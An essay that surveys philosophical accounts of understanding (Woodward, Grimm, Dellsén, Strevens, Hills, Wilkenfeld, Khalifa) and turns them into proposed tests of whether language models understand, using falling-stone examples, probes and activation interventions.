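# Tests of machine understanding based on the philosophy of understanding

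## What is understanding, beyond knowing facts?

A person understands something, in the sense used here, when they know facts about it and see how those facts are connected. Philosophers who study knowledge mostly neglected understanding in the modern period and returned to it at the end of the twentieth century. Computer scientists routinely apply the word to machines, especially to language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), but have not agreed on what it means when applied to them.

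Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), offer a small example of the trouble. Two programs predict how far a dropped object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured falls: this far after one second, that far after two, and so on. EQUATION holds no measurements. It computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds, and g is the acceleration that gravity gives a falling body, about 9.8 metres per second squared at the Earth's surface. On the same test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. (Chen and colleagues made the numbers up, so that the table would win.)

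The formula does worse because it ignores air resistance, or drag. According to NASA's *Falling Object with Air Resistance*, drag grows with the square of the object's speed until it equals the object's weight, and the object then stops speeding up. LOOK-UP's measurements already include the effect of drag.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept both programs' scores but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists, at least partly, in doing well on the test, and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks that a score is only indirect evidence, looks inside the two programs, and picks EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance, which the table leaves implicit at best. Repeating the test would not settle this, since they already agree on the results. A different test might bring them to pick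 the same program. If the table lists only whole seconds, for example, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres for 2.5 seconds and LOOK-UP gives no answer. Dr Benchmark can accept that question as part of a better benchmark and switch to EQUATION without conceding that anything inside the programs matters. The two would still disagree about whether performance is understanding or only a sign of it.

### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding a subject

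Part of the difficulty is that "understand" covers several things. Knowing *that* something is so can be very cheap. A person who looks out of the window knows that it is raining, and can know this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, while knowing next to nothing about why it is raining or when it will stop. Such facts can also pile up without connecting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* has the example of a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook: the student knows a lot and seems to understand very little. (People do say "I understand that the meeting is at two", but there the word usually means no more than "know".)

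Understanding *why* is more demanding. Someone who thinks an arsonist burned the house down, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. This is fairly uncontroversial, but it is less clear whether knowing the right cause is enough. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a person who knows that the Moon's gravity causes the tides because a reliable source said so. Pritchard expects further questions, though, because the person does not yet grasp *how* the Moon's pull moves the sea, and presumably could not work out what the tides would be like if the Moon were closer. Other philosophers think this requires too much, since a person who discovers that the tumble-dryer is unplugged easily understands why it isn't running. One reasonable reading of both cases is that understanding why can be thin or rich. The newcomer to tides lacks the background knowledge that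 links the cause to the effect, whereas the dryer's owner already knows that such machines need current.

People can also understand a *subject matter*, such as quantum mechanics or the US Civil War. Philosophers call this objectual understanding. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, who co-wrote *Machine understanding*, describes its object as a system or structure with "parts or elements that depend upon one another in various ways". Most claims about machine understanding are of this kind, such as the claim that a model understands English, arithmetic, or medicine.

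Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. We choose a teacher or an adviser because one person understands a subject better than another, and an expert who is wrong about a minor detail still understands the field. What makes one person's understanding better depends on the account. It could rest on more basic principles, as Newton's laws of motion are more basic than Kepler's laws of planetary orbits, which follow from them. Or it could let the person do more, and in less familiar conditions. Machines can therefore also be judged to understand something partially. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that today's neural networks often do understand properties of the systems they model, but generally fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because what they have learned does little to unify different phenomena.

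Understanding also always involves a particular system that understands and a particular target that it understands. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying both the system S and the target T in "Does S understand T?" before arguing about the answer. For example, if EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, we need to decide whether to credit it with understanding falling objects or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. S needs the same care, because a language model alone, the same model with web search, and the model with a person coaching it through each step are different systems, and a claim that is true of one may not be true of the others.

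How sure people feel won't settle such questions. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward, or how a helicopter gets its lift, but are badly wrong. A test would therefore help, and to design one we need to define "depend" more exactly.

### Dependence, intervention and counterfactuals

A *dependence relation* holds when one thing varies or is the case because of another. The dependence is often causal, as when faulty wiring starts a fire, but not always. The area of a square depends on the length of its side, though the length does not cause the area.

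For causal dependence there is a convenient notation, the *structural causal model*: a list of variables, plus an equation for each variable that depends on others in the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces it with a gas grill. A falling stone works just as well. Suppose someone drops a stone, and nearby a spring balance has a one-kilogram weight hanging from it. The variables are the place (Earth or Moon), the gravitational acceleration g, the time t since the drop, the distance d that the stone has fallen, and the reading r on the balance, in newtons. If we ignore the air, the equations are:

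- g = 9.8 if the place is Earth, and 1.62 if it is the Moon
- d = 0.5 × g × t²
- r = 1 × g

By convention, we write the effect on the left and its causes on the right. The equals sign therefore has a direction, in that g and t determine d, but d does not determine g. The model does not determine the place or the time, so we supply them. If we set the place to Earth and t to 3, the stone falls 44.1 metres and the balance shows 9.8.

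An *intervention* sets one variable to a value from outside while leaving the rest of the system to respond. On paper, we cross out that variable's equation (if it has one), write in the new value, and solve again. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been otherwise, and the model makes it true or false by the same procedure. Here are two interventions next to the original case:

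| | Place | g | Balance reading r | Distance after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Earth | 9.8 | 9.8 | 44.1 m |
| Drop the stone on the Moon | Moon | 1.62 | 1.62 | 7.3 m |
| Jam the balance's needle at 1.62 | Earth | 9.8 | 1.62 | 44.1 m |

The Moon row uses the figure for lunar gravity in NASA's *Moon*. It gives the true counterfactual that the stone would have fallen 7.3 metres in 3 seconds if someone had dropped it on the Moon instead.

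The needle row distinguishes dependence from mere correlation. As long as nobody interferes, the reading predicts the fall perfectly. Whenever the balance shows 1.62, the stone drops 7.3 metres in 3 seconds. But jamming the needle doesn't change the fall, because g determines both the reading and the fall, and the reading has no effect on the stone. In the equations, an intervention on a variable can change only that variable and those that depend on it. A person who had only watched, without intervening, could reasonably conclude that the reading matters.

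LOOK-UP has no row for the Moon, so for 3 seconds it can only return the distance measured on Earth. Someone could add a table for the Moon, and then one for Mars, but each new condition would need new measurements. EQUATION can give the correct distance for the Moon, but only if g can be changed. If the programmer typed in 9.8 as a fixed number, EQUATION will return 44.1 metres for the Moon as well.

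Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, base their account of explanatory depth on this difference. Galileo's law of fall, with its constant of 4.9, still holds if we change the height of the drop, but not if we change the planet. Newton's laws hold on other planets too, because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that perhaps the most fundamental way one explanation can be deeper than another is by making explicit a dependence that the other leaves implicit.

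They also consider a doctored version of Galileo's law that gives correct results at a handful of heights and wrong ones everywhere in between, and conclude that it explains nothing. LOOK-UP is not quite as bad, since between its entries it gives no answer rather than a wrong one. But it has the same gaps, so changing the time even slightly from any entry gives no answer.

The 83% still matters. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that a deeper generalisation can be less accurate, and they note that in biology and the social sciences the shallower one is often more accurate within its own domain. LOOK-UP is the better tool for someone who needs distances on Earth at the listed times. On the Moon, the formula is more accurate, because its main error comes from air resistance and the Moon has no appreciable atmosphere. NASA's *The Apollo 15 Hammer-Feather Drop* (2018) recounts how the astronaut David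 Scott dropped a hammer and a feather together on the lunar surface, and they fell at the same rate.

### Looking inside a language model

We can tell LOOK-UP and EQUATION apart by reading their programs. Nobody can do that with a language model, at least not directly, because of how these systems are made.

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Repeating this *next-token prediction* many times produces a long answer. During training, an algorithm goes through enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the model's *weights*, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. Further training favours answers that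 people or automatic checks rate highly.

At no point does anyone write in a rule about falling stones. Suppose a model completes "On the Moon, a stone dropped from rest falls for 3 seconds and covers" with "7.3 metres". Maybe the training text contained that sentence, or one very like it. Or maybe the weights have come to carry out something like 0.5 × g × t², with a g that changes with the place. In the first case there is a LOOK-UP in there and in the second an EQUATION, and the printed answer is the same either way. (A mixture is also possible, and the two cases are really ends of a range.)

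To tell them apart, we can ask more questions or look at the steps between input and output. Most language models are *transformers*, networks made of a stack of layers, often dozens. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, does more arithmetic on it, and passes the revised lists to the next layer. The model uses the last token's final list to compute the probabilities for what comes next. An *activation* is the list of numbers computed for one token at one layer, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Activations are different for every text, while the weights are fixed after training.

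A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. In the stone example, they could run the model on a thousand sentences about dropped objects, half set on Earth and half on the Moon, and save the activation at, for example, the last token in layer 20. They would then fit a simple rule, typically one that multiplies each number in the activation by some factor, adds the results, and returns "Moon" if the total is above zero. They would test the rule on sentences not used in the fitting. If it does well, the activations at that point carry information about where the scene takes place.

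This result is weaker than it may sound, because a probe could pick up something that the model computes but never uses. Similarly, the balance's needle carried perfect information about gravity, but the stone's fall did not depend on the needle.

So researchers also intervene. They run the model on the Earth sentence, pause at layer 20, overwrite the activation (for instance with the one they saved from the matching Moon sentence), and run the remaining layers. This is the same operation as crossing out an equation and writing in a value, applied to the network. If the answer changes from 44.1 metres to 7.3, something in that activation affected the answer. If it stays at 44.1, perhaps the probe had found information the model doesn't use to produce the answer, or perhaps the model holds the same information in a second place that nobody overwrote.

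Many philosophers hold that to understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another, though they disagree about what grasping requires. Does this idea give us criteria we can check in a language model, by questioning it and by examining and altering its activations? If a model met all of these criteria, would it still lack anything we mean by understanding?

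## What does it take to grasp a dependence?

A teacher tells her class that a stone dropped from 44.1 metres lands after 3 seconds on Earth but needs about 7.4 seconds on the Moon (leaving air resistance aside). She also tells them why: the Moon's gravity is weaker, so the stone gains speed more slowly. One pupil learns the explanation by heart, writes it out in the exam and gets full marks. Afterwards the teacher asks him how long the same drop would take on Mars, where gravity is stronger than on the Moon and weaker than on Earth. He has no idea. (It would take somewhere between 3 and 7.4 seconds.) He also can't say whether a heavier stone would reach the Moon's surface sooner. (It wouldn't.)

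Almost no philosopher would say that this pupil fully understands why stones fall slowly on the Moon, but philosophers disagree about what he lacks. They usually call it *grasp*. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, starts from the view that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He admits that "grasp" is only a placeholder for whatever connection between a mind and an explanation gives the person understanding. To replace the placeholder, we need to know what the pupil has to grasp and what grasping it involves. Most accounts cover one of these in much more detail than the other.

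### What the thinker grasps

James Woodward's theory of explanation is the source of the idea that nearly everyone else uses. Woodward holds that a good explanation names a cause and also lets us answer "What if things had been different?" questions, such as what the outcome would have been if someone had set the cause to another value. A generalisation can support such answers only if it still holds when the values change, and some generalisations hold under many more changes than others. Newton's laws are deeper than Galileo's law of fall, in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because they let us answer more of these questions.

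The theory works best for causes, where interventions such as jamming the balance's needle show which way the dependence runs. But many dependences are not causal. In *Manipulation is key*, Elber-Dorozko (2018) notes a standing criticism of views that allow non-causal explanations: it is unclear how to tell the dependences that explain from those that don't. If the side of a square had been 4 metres, its area would have been 16 square metres, and if the area had been 16 square metres, the side would have been 4 metres. Most people would say that the side explains the area, but nobody can test this by changing one and waiting to see whether the other follows.

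Woodward's theory is also about explanations, and a person can have a good explanation and do nothing with it, as the pupil does. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm applies the what-if questions to the mind of the person who understands. He defends the idea, at least as old as Aristotle, that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. Pritchard has a well-known counterexample, which resembles his case of the tides. In Grimm's retelling, a house burns down and the fire chief tells the family's young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes him and, because the chief is a reliable source, knows that the wiring was the cause. But the boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down.

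Grimm replies that "knowing the cause" can mean two things, and he illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Suppose someone uses a calculator to add 207 and 86 and accepts the answer, 293. She knows a necessary truth without seeing that it is necessary. She could also accept "and necessarily so" on trust, and no number of further sentences accepted this way would make her see that the sum must be 293. Grimm thinks causes are similar. The boy can merely accept the sentence about the wiring, or he can see how the wiring and the fire are related, and so see that with sound wires there would have been no fire, other things being equal. If he sees this, he knows a *modal relation*, meaning a relation between how one thing might have varied and how another would have responded. Grimm holds that this relation is the primary object of understanding, and that the sentence describing it is secondary.

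Pritchard would probably ask for more, since the boy still can't say what about the wiring started the fire. Grimm treats understanding as a matter of degree. A cook whose eyes water understands that the onions are responsible. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds do it understands more, and can tell that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. If we deny that the cook has any understanding, it is hard to see why we should say the chemist has any, because the chemistry itself depends on physics.

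That seems right, but it sets a very low minimum for understanding. Grimm suspects that nobody can genuinely accept a "because" sentence without seeing that changing the cause would change the effect. If so, the pupil already understands a little, and so does almost anyone who has ever believed a correct statement about a cause. Grimm welcomes this result, though it makes asking how much the pupil understands much more useful than asking whether he does.

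In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén proposes that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive *dependency model* of it, and that she understands it better the more accurate and comprehensive the model is. A dependency model represents which things depend on which, causally or otherwise, and which things do not depend on each other. It loses accuracy when it gets a relation wrong, and comprehensiveness when it leaves one out. Sometimes a person has to give up some accuracy to gain comprehensiveness, or the reverse, which is why a simplified model can improve understanding. How good a model has to be varies with the setting, so what counts as understanding human mating is different for a physician and an ecologist.

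Dellsén can allow for understanding without explanation because recognizing what a thing does not depend on is also part of understanding it. Galileo showed that the acceleration of a falling body does not depend on its mass. This removes a dependence that people had wrongly assumed, so anyone who learns it understands falling better, though it doesn't explain why anything falls as it does. Dellsén also discusses facts that may have no explanation, such as the values of certain fundamental constants in physics. A person can still correctly represent such a constant as depending on nothing further.

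There is a gap in this definition, according to Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*. They think that someone could meet it and still understand a science only as a layperson does. Their example is a standard model of predators and prey, the Lotka–Volterra equations:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of hares in an area, y is the number of lynxes, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. The hares breed at rate α and lose βxy to the lynxes. The lynxes gain δxy from the hares they eat and die off at rate γ. So the hares increase whenever there are fewer than α/β lynxes, and the lynxes increase whenever there are more than γ/δ hares. When lynxes are scarce, the hares multiply. The lynxes, with plenty to eat, then multiply too, until there are so many that the hares decline. Then the lynxes starve,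 and the cycle starts again.

Suppose someone knows only which factors affect which. She knows that the growth of the hares depends on their breeding and on the lynxes, and that the growth of the lynxes depends on their death rate and on the hares. She has every dependence right and none missing, so her model is accurate and comprehensive in Dellsén's sense, but she could not work out the cycle from it. Linnemann and Michels therefore also measure the quality of a person's model by how close it comes to the established scientific models of the subject. They don't fully develop this measure, and they concede that a broader notion of accuracy might serve the same purpose. Broadening accuracy looks safer, because their measure would seem to give no credit to a scientist who discovers a dependence before there is any established model of it.

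In their other amendment, Linnemann and Michels would attach information about a model's limits to the dependency model. A physicist who treats a basketball as a point that doesn't spin knows roughly when spin or air would spoil the answer. A biologist who counts the fish in a lake with a net knows that the smallest ones slip through the mesh. These facts concern how a model relates to the world, so they don't fit in a diagram of what depends on what inside the lake. In section 1's example, a person who applies d = 0.5 × g × t² to a feather in a living room is right about how the fall depends on g but doesn't know where the formula stops working.

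In an older tradition, understanding depends on how much a few principles can cover. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Michael Friedman challenged theorists of explanation in 1974 to show how explanations give us understanding. He proposed that they reduce the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, Kepler's laws of the planets and Galileo's law of fall look unrelated, but both follow from Newton's laws (approximately, in Galileo's case). Philip Kitcher later recast the idea, arguing that we understand more when we can derive more facts by reusing fewer patterns of argument. Freeborn's complaint that neural networks do little to unify different phenomena belongs to this tradition.

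However, a rule can be economical and still miss the dependence. The spring balance with its one-kilogram weight shows the same number as g, so the rule d = 0.5 × r × t², where r is the reading, gives the right distance on any planet and is as short as the formula with g. But if the needle jams, the rule gives the wrong distance. Kitcher responds to such cases by comparing whole bodies of belief. Most stones fall with no balance nearby, so a person who relied on the needle would need another rule for those. This resolves the needle case, but it is much less obvious that the most economical system will always be the one that gets the dependences right.

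### What grasping consists in

A person might have the right object of understanding, such as an excellent dependency model, and still stand in the wrong relation to it. Strevens argues that believing a correct explanation, or even knowing it, is not enough for understanding. In one of his examples, many models in population biology assume that every animal in a group is equally likely to mate with every other. Real animals often mate with their neighbours, in which case the model underestimates inbreeding. Biologists tend to keep the assumption and compensate by running the model with a smaller population than the real one. They call this smaller number the *effective population*, and they calculate it with different formulas for different ways of life.

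Strevens imagines a student who, to pass an exam, memorises which formula goes with which kind of case. In any straightforward case, the student builds a suitable model and gets the right answer. The student believes the explanation, learned it from a competent teacher, and on Strevens's view knows it. But the student has no idea why anyone would put a number other than the size of the population into the model, and so understands only in part. Knowing the definition of "effective population" wouldn't fix this, because the student could memorise that too.

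Strevens proposes that the student lacks an ability to recognise things. To grasp a property is to be able to tell when something has it. Dog owners can follow an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell without any theory of what makes an animal a dog, because they can recognise a dog. To grasp a whole explanation is to recognise its components and how they fit together. Strevens argues for this in detail only for fairly simple properties, though he expects it to extend to causal relations. That extension matters most here. Recognising that one thing depends on another seems to require knowing what would happen to the one if the other changed, so the proposal may well need the what-if questions after all.

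Alison Hills requires a longer list of abilities, which she calls *cognitive control*. According to Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, they include being able to follow someone else's explanation of why p, explain why p in one's own words, and draw the conclusion p from the reason q. Hills also expects a person who understands to reach correct conclusions in similar cases. In her motivating example, a child learns from her parents that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. Supposing this is true, the child knows it, because she believes it and her parents are reliable. But she may be unable to judge a case in which giving would cost the donor far more, or in which the need isn't pressing.

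One difficulty for Hills is that a person can have some of the abilities on her list and lack others. Some mechanics can predict how an engine will respond to almost any change but are very bad at putting this into words. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand a thing without being able to articulate it. If so, explaining in one's own words is good evidence of understanding but not part of what understanding is.

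In *Scientific understanding* (2015), Henk de Regt describes understanding a phenomenon as the ability to use a theory to predict how the system will behave. This requires the theory to be *intelligible* to the person using it. He and Dennis Dieks propose testing intelligibility by whether scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist knows at once that a fall will take longer under weaker gravity, without using the formula. Which theories pass this test depends on the scientists' skills and background, so it can change over time, as de Regt and Dieks point out in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003).

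De Regt says explicitly that the crucial condition is intelligibility and not truth. This fits the way that scientists use models they know to be false, such as the ideal gas, but it opens the door rather wide. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Dellsén remarks that a person could understand the phlogiston theory perfectly and have only a limited understanding of heat. (How much truth understanding needs is a dispute of its own, which comes up again later, along with the question of awareness.)

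Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, gives a different explanation of why memorising falls short. A fellow graduate student of his memorised an entire logic proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the general strategy, the rules of the system, and some know-how for filling in the rest, and can rebuild the whole proof from these. Wilkenfeld holds that this ability is what understanding consists of, and doesn't just accompany it. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation.

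He defines "shorter" with a measure from statistics, the *minimum description length*. We add the length of a general hypothesis about some data to the length of whatever else we must write down to recover the data, and look for the hypothesis that gives the smallest total. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be shortened to "alternate, starting with 0", but a thousand random digits can't be shortened. The table in LOOK-UP grows with every new measurement, while EQUATION stays the same length however many distances we calculate with it.

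Wilkenfeld acknowledges that this gives some odd results. Suppose that 22 noisy measurements come from a quadratic curve, and that a much more complicated curve also fits the noise. Anyone who wants to reproduce exactly these 22 numbers is better off with the complicated curve than with the quadratic plus a list of 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve therefore gives a better understanding of *those data*, but adds that the quadratic gives a better understanding of their place in the wider world, because it predicts future measurements better. Some compressions also look nothing like understanding. For example, a computer might shorten a proof by exploiting runs of similar symbols. Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about persons, who would hardly ever store a proof that way. This leaves open whether a machine understands its material if it compresses it well, but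 in a way no person would.

Strevens, Hills, de Regt and Wilkenfeld all take grasping to be at least partly a matter of what a person can do. Christoph Kelp calls philosophers who stress abilities "manipulationists" and contrasts them with "explanationists", who think understanding is essentially knowledge of correct explanations. Kareem Khalifa is probably the most thorough explanationist. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* starts from the *explanatory nexus* of a fact, which consists of all its correct explanations and the relations between them. On his view, a person understands the fact better the more completely she grasps the nexus and the more her grasp resembles scientific knowledge.

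An explanationist can reply that the student with the formulas doesn't know enough, and in particular doesn't know why a smaller number makes up for mating between neighbours. Strevens can answer that a determined student would memorise that too. Khalifa's appeal to *scientific* knowledge helps the explanationist more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he has in mind the way scientists test explanations, rule out the inadequate ones and settle on those with good support. A rote learner can repeat the result of this process but could not carry it out. Khalifa agrees that carrying it out takes abilities, but denies that they are special. Emily Sullivan similarly argues that even the plainest knowledge needs an ability. For example, I know that the traffic light is red only if I would have got the colour right had it been green.

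By this stage the two camps hold fairly similar views. Strevens finds the division useful but warns against insisting on a sharp line. Two kinds of case are still a problem for Khalifa. The first is Dellsén's examples. If a person can understand a constant that has no explanation, then understanding can't always be knowledge of explanations. The second concerns belief, which knowledge normally requires. Hannon discusses Wilkenfeld's example of a scientist who correctly works out that a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A cover-up then exposes him to so much false evidence that he is only 30% confident of it. He still has a detailed model of how the seal would have caused the explosion, and Wilkenfeld thinks he still understands why it happened. Hannon disagrees. If asked why the shuttle exploded, the scientist would say that he didn't know or would give the wrong cause.

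### What the pupil lacks

Here is how each of these philosophers' views could apply to the pupil who memorised the explanation about the Moon, though none of them discusses him.

| Account | What the pupil lacks |
|---|---|
| Grimm, following Woodward | Answers to more than the simplest what-if question. At most he sees that the stone would have landed sooner if gravity had been stronger |
| Dellsén | Most of the model. He has an arrow from gravity to the time of the fall, and nothing about height, mass or air |
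| Friedman and Kitcher | Any connection between this fact and others that follow from the same laws, such as the swing of a pendulum |
| Strevens | The ability to recognise weak gravity elsewhere, for example in film of astronauts taking long, slow hops |
| Hills | The ability to put the explanation in his own words and to draw the right conclusion about Mars |
| de Regt | A sense of roughly what will happen, before any calculation |
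| Wilkenfeld | A short rule from which he could rebuild the explanation if he forgot it |
| Khalifa | Grounds for rejecting a rival explanation, such as that the stone is slow because the Moon has no air (which would, if anything, speed it up) |

All of these philosophers would expect a pupil who understood the matter well to cope when the conditions change. He should be able to say roughly what would happen on Mars, and that a heavier stone would make no difference. For Hills and de Regt, coping with changed conditions is a large part of what understanding is, while for Dellsén it is what we should expect from someone with a good model, and for Khalifa from someone who knows enough.

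The differences between these views are clearer with a more industrious pupil. Suppose she memorises the correct answers to two hundred what-if questions about falling stones, covering every planet, a range of heights, and light and heavy stones. On those questions, nobody could tell her from a classmate who works the answers out. Wilkenfeld's verdict is the clearest. She has stored more but compressed nothing, so she is hardly any closer to understanding. Hills would want to ask her a question she hasn't memorised. Dellsén's view is harder to apply. He uses "grasp" as shorthand for whatever relation holds between a mind and a model, and he allows that a person might represent a model as a set of sentences. A long enough list of truths about what depends on what could then qualify, even if the person derives nothing from it. Most readers will probably feel that it shouldn't. If so, having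 a good internal model is not enough, and the person must also be able to use it.

### Does luck destroy understanding?

Suppose that the classmate who does work out the answers ended up in his class by chance, and that every other teacher in the school is wrong about the Moon. Many philosophers would say that this luck prevents him from *knowing* why stones fall slowly there, because he could so easily have believed something false. If he still understands why they do, then understanding is not a kind of knowledge, and Grimm and Khalifa are both wrong.

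Jonathan Kvanvig argues that a person can understand something without knowing it. In his example, a reader learns why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from an accurate history book, but most of the other books she could have picked up are full of errors. Kvanvig says that she lacks knowledge but still understands. If her beliefs are true, her understanding depends on how she connects them, and those connections are the same however she came across the book.

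Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, answers with cases in which luck does seem to matter. A blacksmith likes to heat his anvil until the chestnuts on it burst, and to time his hammer to touch each one at that moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the blow itself shatters the chestnut. Becky, a passer-by, concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but on almost any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the chestnut broke. In another case, Albert has swallowed a hallucinogen and "sees" his dog knock over a vase, while the dog is in fact knocking it over in exactly that way.

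Pritchard and Hills take positions in between. Both think a person can understand after finding the one good source among many bad ones. Pritchard denies that a person can understand through a hallucination that happens to match the facts. Hills adds a case in which a student correctly works out why Napoleon was a great general. A trusted teacher then says, out of dislike, that he wasn't, and the student ignores the teacher. Hills thinks the student understands but no longer knows. Hannon doesn't share the intuition, and points out that "you understand why, but you don't know why" sounds wrong, as Hills admits.

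Wilkenfeld and two colleagues gave each participant one of four versions of the blacksmith story, which Hannon describes. Becky's belief was true in the ordinary way in one version, false in another, and true by luck in a third, as in Grimm's original. In the fourth, she hallucinated what really happened. Some participants then judged whether she knew why the chestnut broke, and others judged whether she understood why. The two judgements did not differ significantly in any version, and luck had little effect on either. So Grimm seems to be right that knowledge and understanding go together, at least in ordinary usage, but perhaps wrong that luck destroys them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the evidence from such studies mixed, and they show how people use the words, which may not settle what understanding is.

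The lucky pupil and a classmate with a more secure education would give the same answers about Mars, presumably for the same reasons, so no examination of their present abilities or thinking would tell them apart. Someone who sides with Kvanvig can therefore judge a language model by its present behaviour and inner workings. Someone who sides with Grimm would also want to know how it was trained, and how easily the same training could have left it with false beliefs.

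## Which tests follow from these accounts?

The six tests described here are a synthesis that no single author proposes. Each one turns a requirement that philosophers set for a person who understands into something we can check in a machine. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) similarly recommends treating philosophical accounts as hypotheses about how people reason, which psychologists and neuroscientists can then test.

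All six tests concern how a system behaves now and what goes on inside it, so none of them covers the training history that Grimm would want to know about.

### Testing the answers

The *what-if test* comes from Woodward's theory of explanation and Grimm's use of it. We ask the system what would happen if some condition were different, and compare its answers with the true ones. Some of the changes have to be unlike anything in the training data, because otherwise the system could pass from memory, like the pupil who memorised two hundred answers. The system passes if its answers change when they should, by the right amount, and otherwise stay the same. It fails if, for example, it gives the Earth distance when asked about the Moon. For Dellsén, understanding a thing includes knowing what it does not depend on, so the test should also include questions like "What if the stone were twice as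 heavy?", where the answer should stay the same.

To test for causal dependence, we need questions in which someone sets a value rather than questions in which we only observe it. If we say only that the spring balance from section 1 shows 1.62, the best answer for a 3-second fall is 7.3 metres. If we say that someone on Earth has jammed the needle there, the answer is 44.1 metres. A system that has learned only that readings and falls are correlated will answer 7.3 metres both times. Freeborn expresses this difference in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. P(p | X = x) is the probability of p when we observe that X has the value x, and P(p | do(X = x)) is the probability of p when someone sets X to x.

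Passing a test does not show how the system arrived at its answers. It may have memorised them, and outsiders often can't rule this out because they can't find out what was in the training data.

Three stones illustrate the *same-situation test*. Someone throws the first upwards at 5 metres per second from a balcony 10 metres above the ground. Someone else drops the second from a window 1.3 metres above the balcony. Both stones pass the balcony on the way down at 5 metres per second and land about one second later. A third stone, dropped from the balcony itself, takes 1.4 seconds to land. A system passes if it treats the first two stones alike from the balcony down and the third one differently.

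This test also draws on Dellsén, because the rest of the fall does not depend on how the stone came to be there. Strevens supports only half of it. On Strevens's view, a person grasps a property better the more reliably she can tell its instances from other things, and the greater the variety of instances she can recognise. But he denies that being able to recognise the same instance under many conditions adds to her grasp. Freeborn provides the other half with a *robustness test*. Let ω be a situation, let π be a change that leaves everything relevant to the answer as it was, and let p̂(S, ω) be the answer that system S gives in ω. Then we require

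p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

for every situation in the domain and every such change. Freeborn offers this as a necessary condition for doing more than memorising. It can't be sufficient, since a program that answers "44.1 metres" to everything meets it perfectly, and so the same-situation test also includes situations that differ. Even then, a system could sort the three stones correctly and give the wrong time for each of them.

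### Testing what is inside

If understanding consists in having a good model, as Dellsén holds, something in the system should serve as that model. In the *inner-variables test*, we look, usually with probes, for internal states that stand for the domain's variables, and check whether these states are related to each other in the same way as the variables. For falling stones, some feature of the activations should vary with gravity, and its value for Mars should lie between its values for the Moon and Earth. Freeborn calls such a match a structure-preserving mapping, and it only has to preserve the relations that matter for the property in question. The system fails if we find no such states, or if its "gravity" state shifts whenever we change the stone's colour.

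We have to decide how to read the internal states before we see the results, because an investigator with enough freedom could find almost any variable in a large enough set of numbers.

Passing does not show whether the system uses the information we found in it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person who often misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, even though researchers have found information corresponding to the law in that person's brain. We would probably hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

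The *causal-use test* deals with this problem by combining Woodward's interventions with the view that a person must be able to use what she has. We overwrite the internal state for gravity with its lunar value and see whether the answer drops from 44.1 metres to 7.3. We can then ask the altered system for the balance reading, which should also drop, and for the height of the tower, which should not. The system fails if the answer stays the same, moves to a wrong value, or turns into gibberish. One pass doesn't show that the system uses the same state in other cases. The overwriting may also have pushed the network into a condition it never reaches by itself, in which case the result may tell us little about how it normally works.

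The *generality test* comes from Friedman, Kitcher and Wilkenfeld. We check whether one compact mechanism produces the right answers over many cases, including new ones. Freeborn, like Wilkenfeld, measures compactness by minimum description length, and requires that

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L is length, D is the data, H is a hypothesis about the data, and D | H is the part of the data that H leaves out. If Chen and colleagues' imaginary test had 100 questions, the formula in EQUATION plus 24 corrections would cover them all, while a complete table would need 100 entries.

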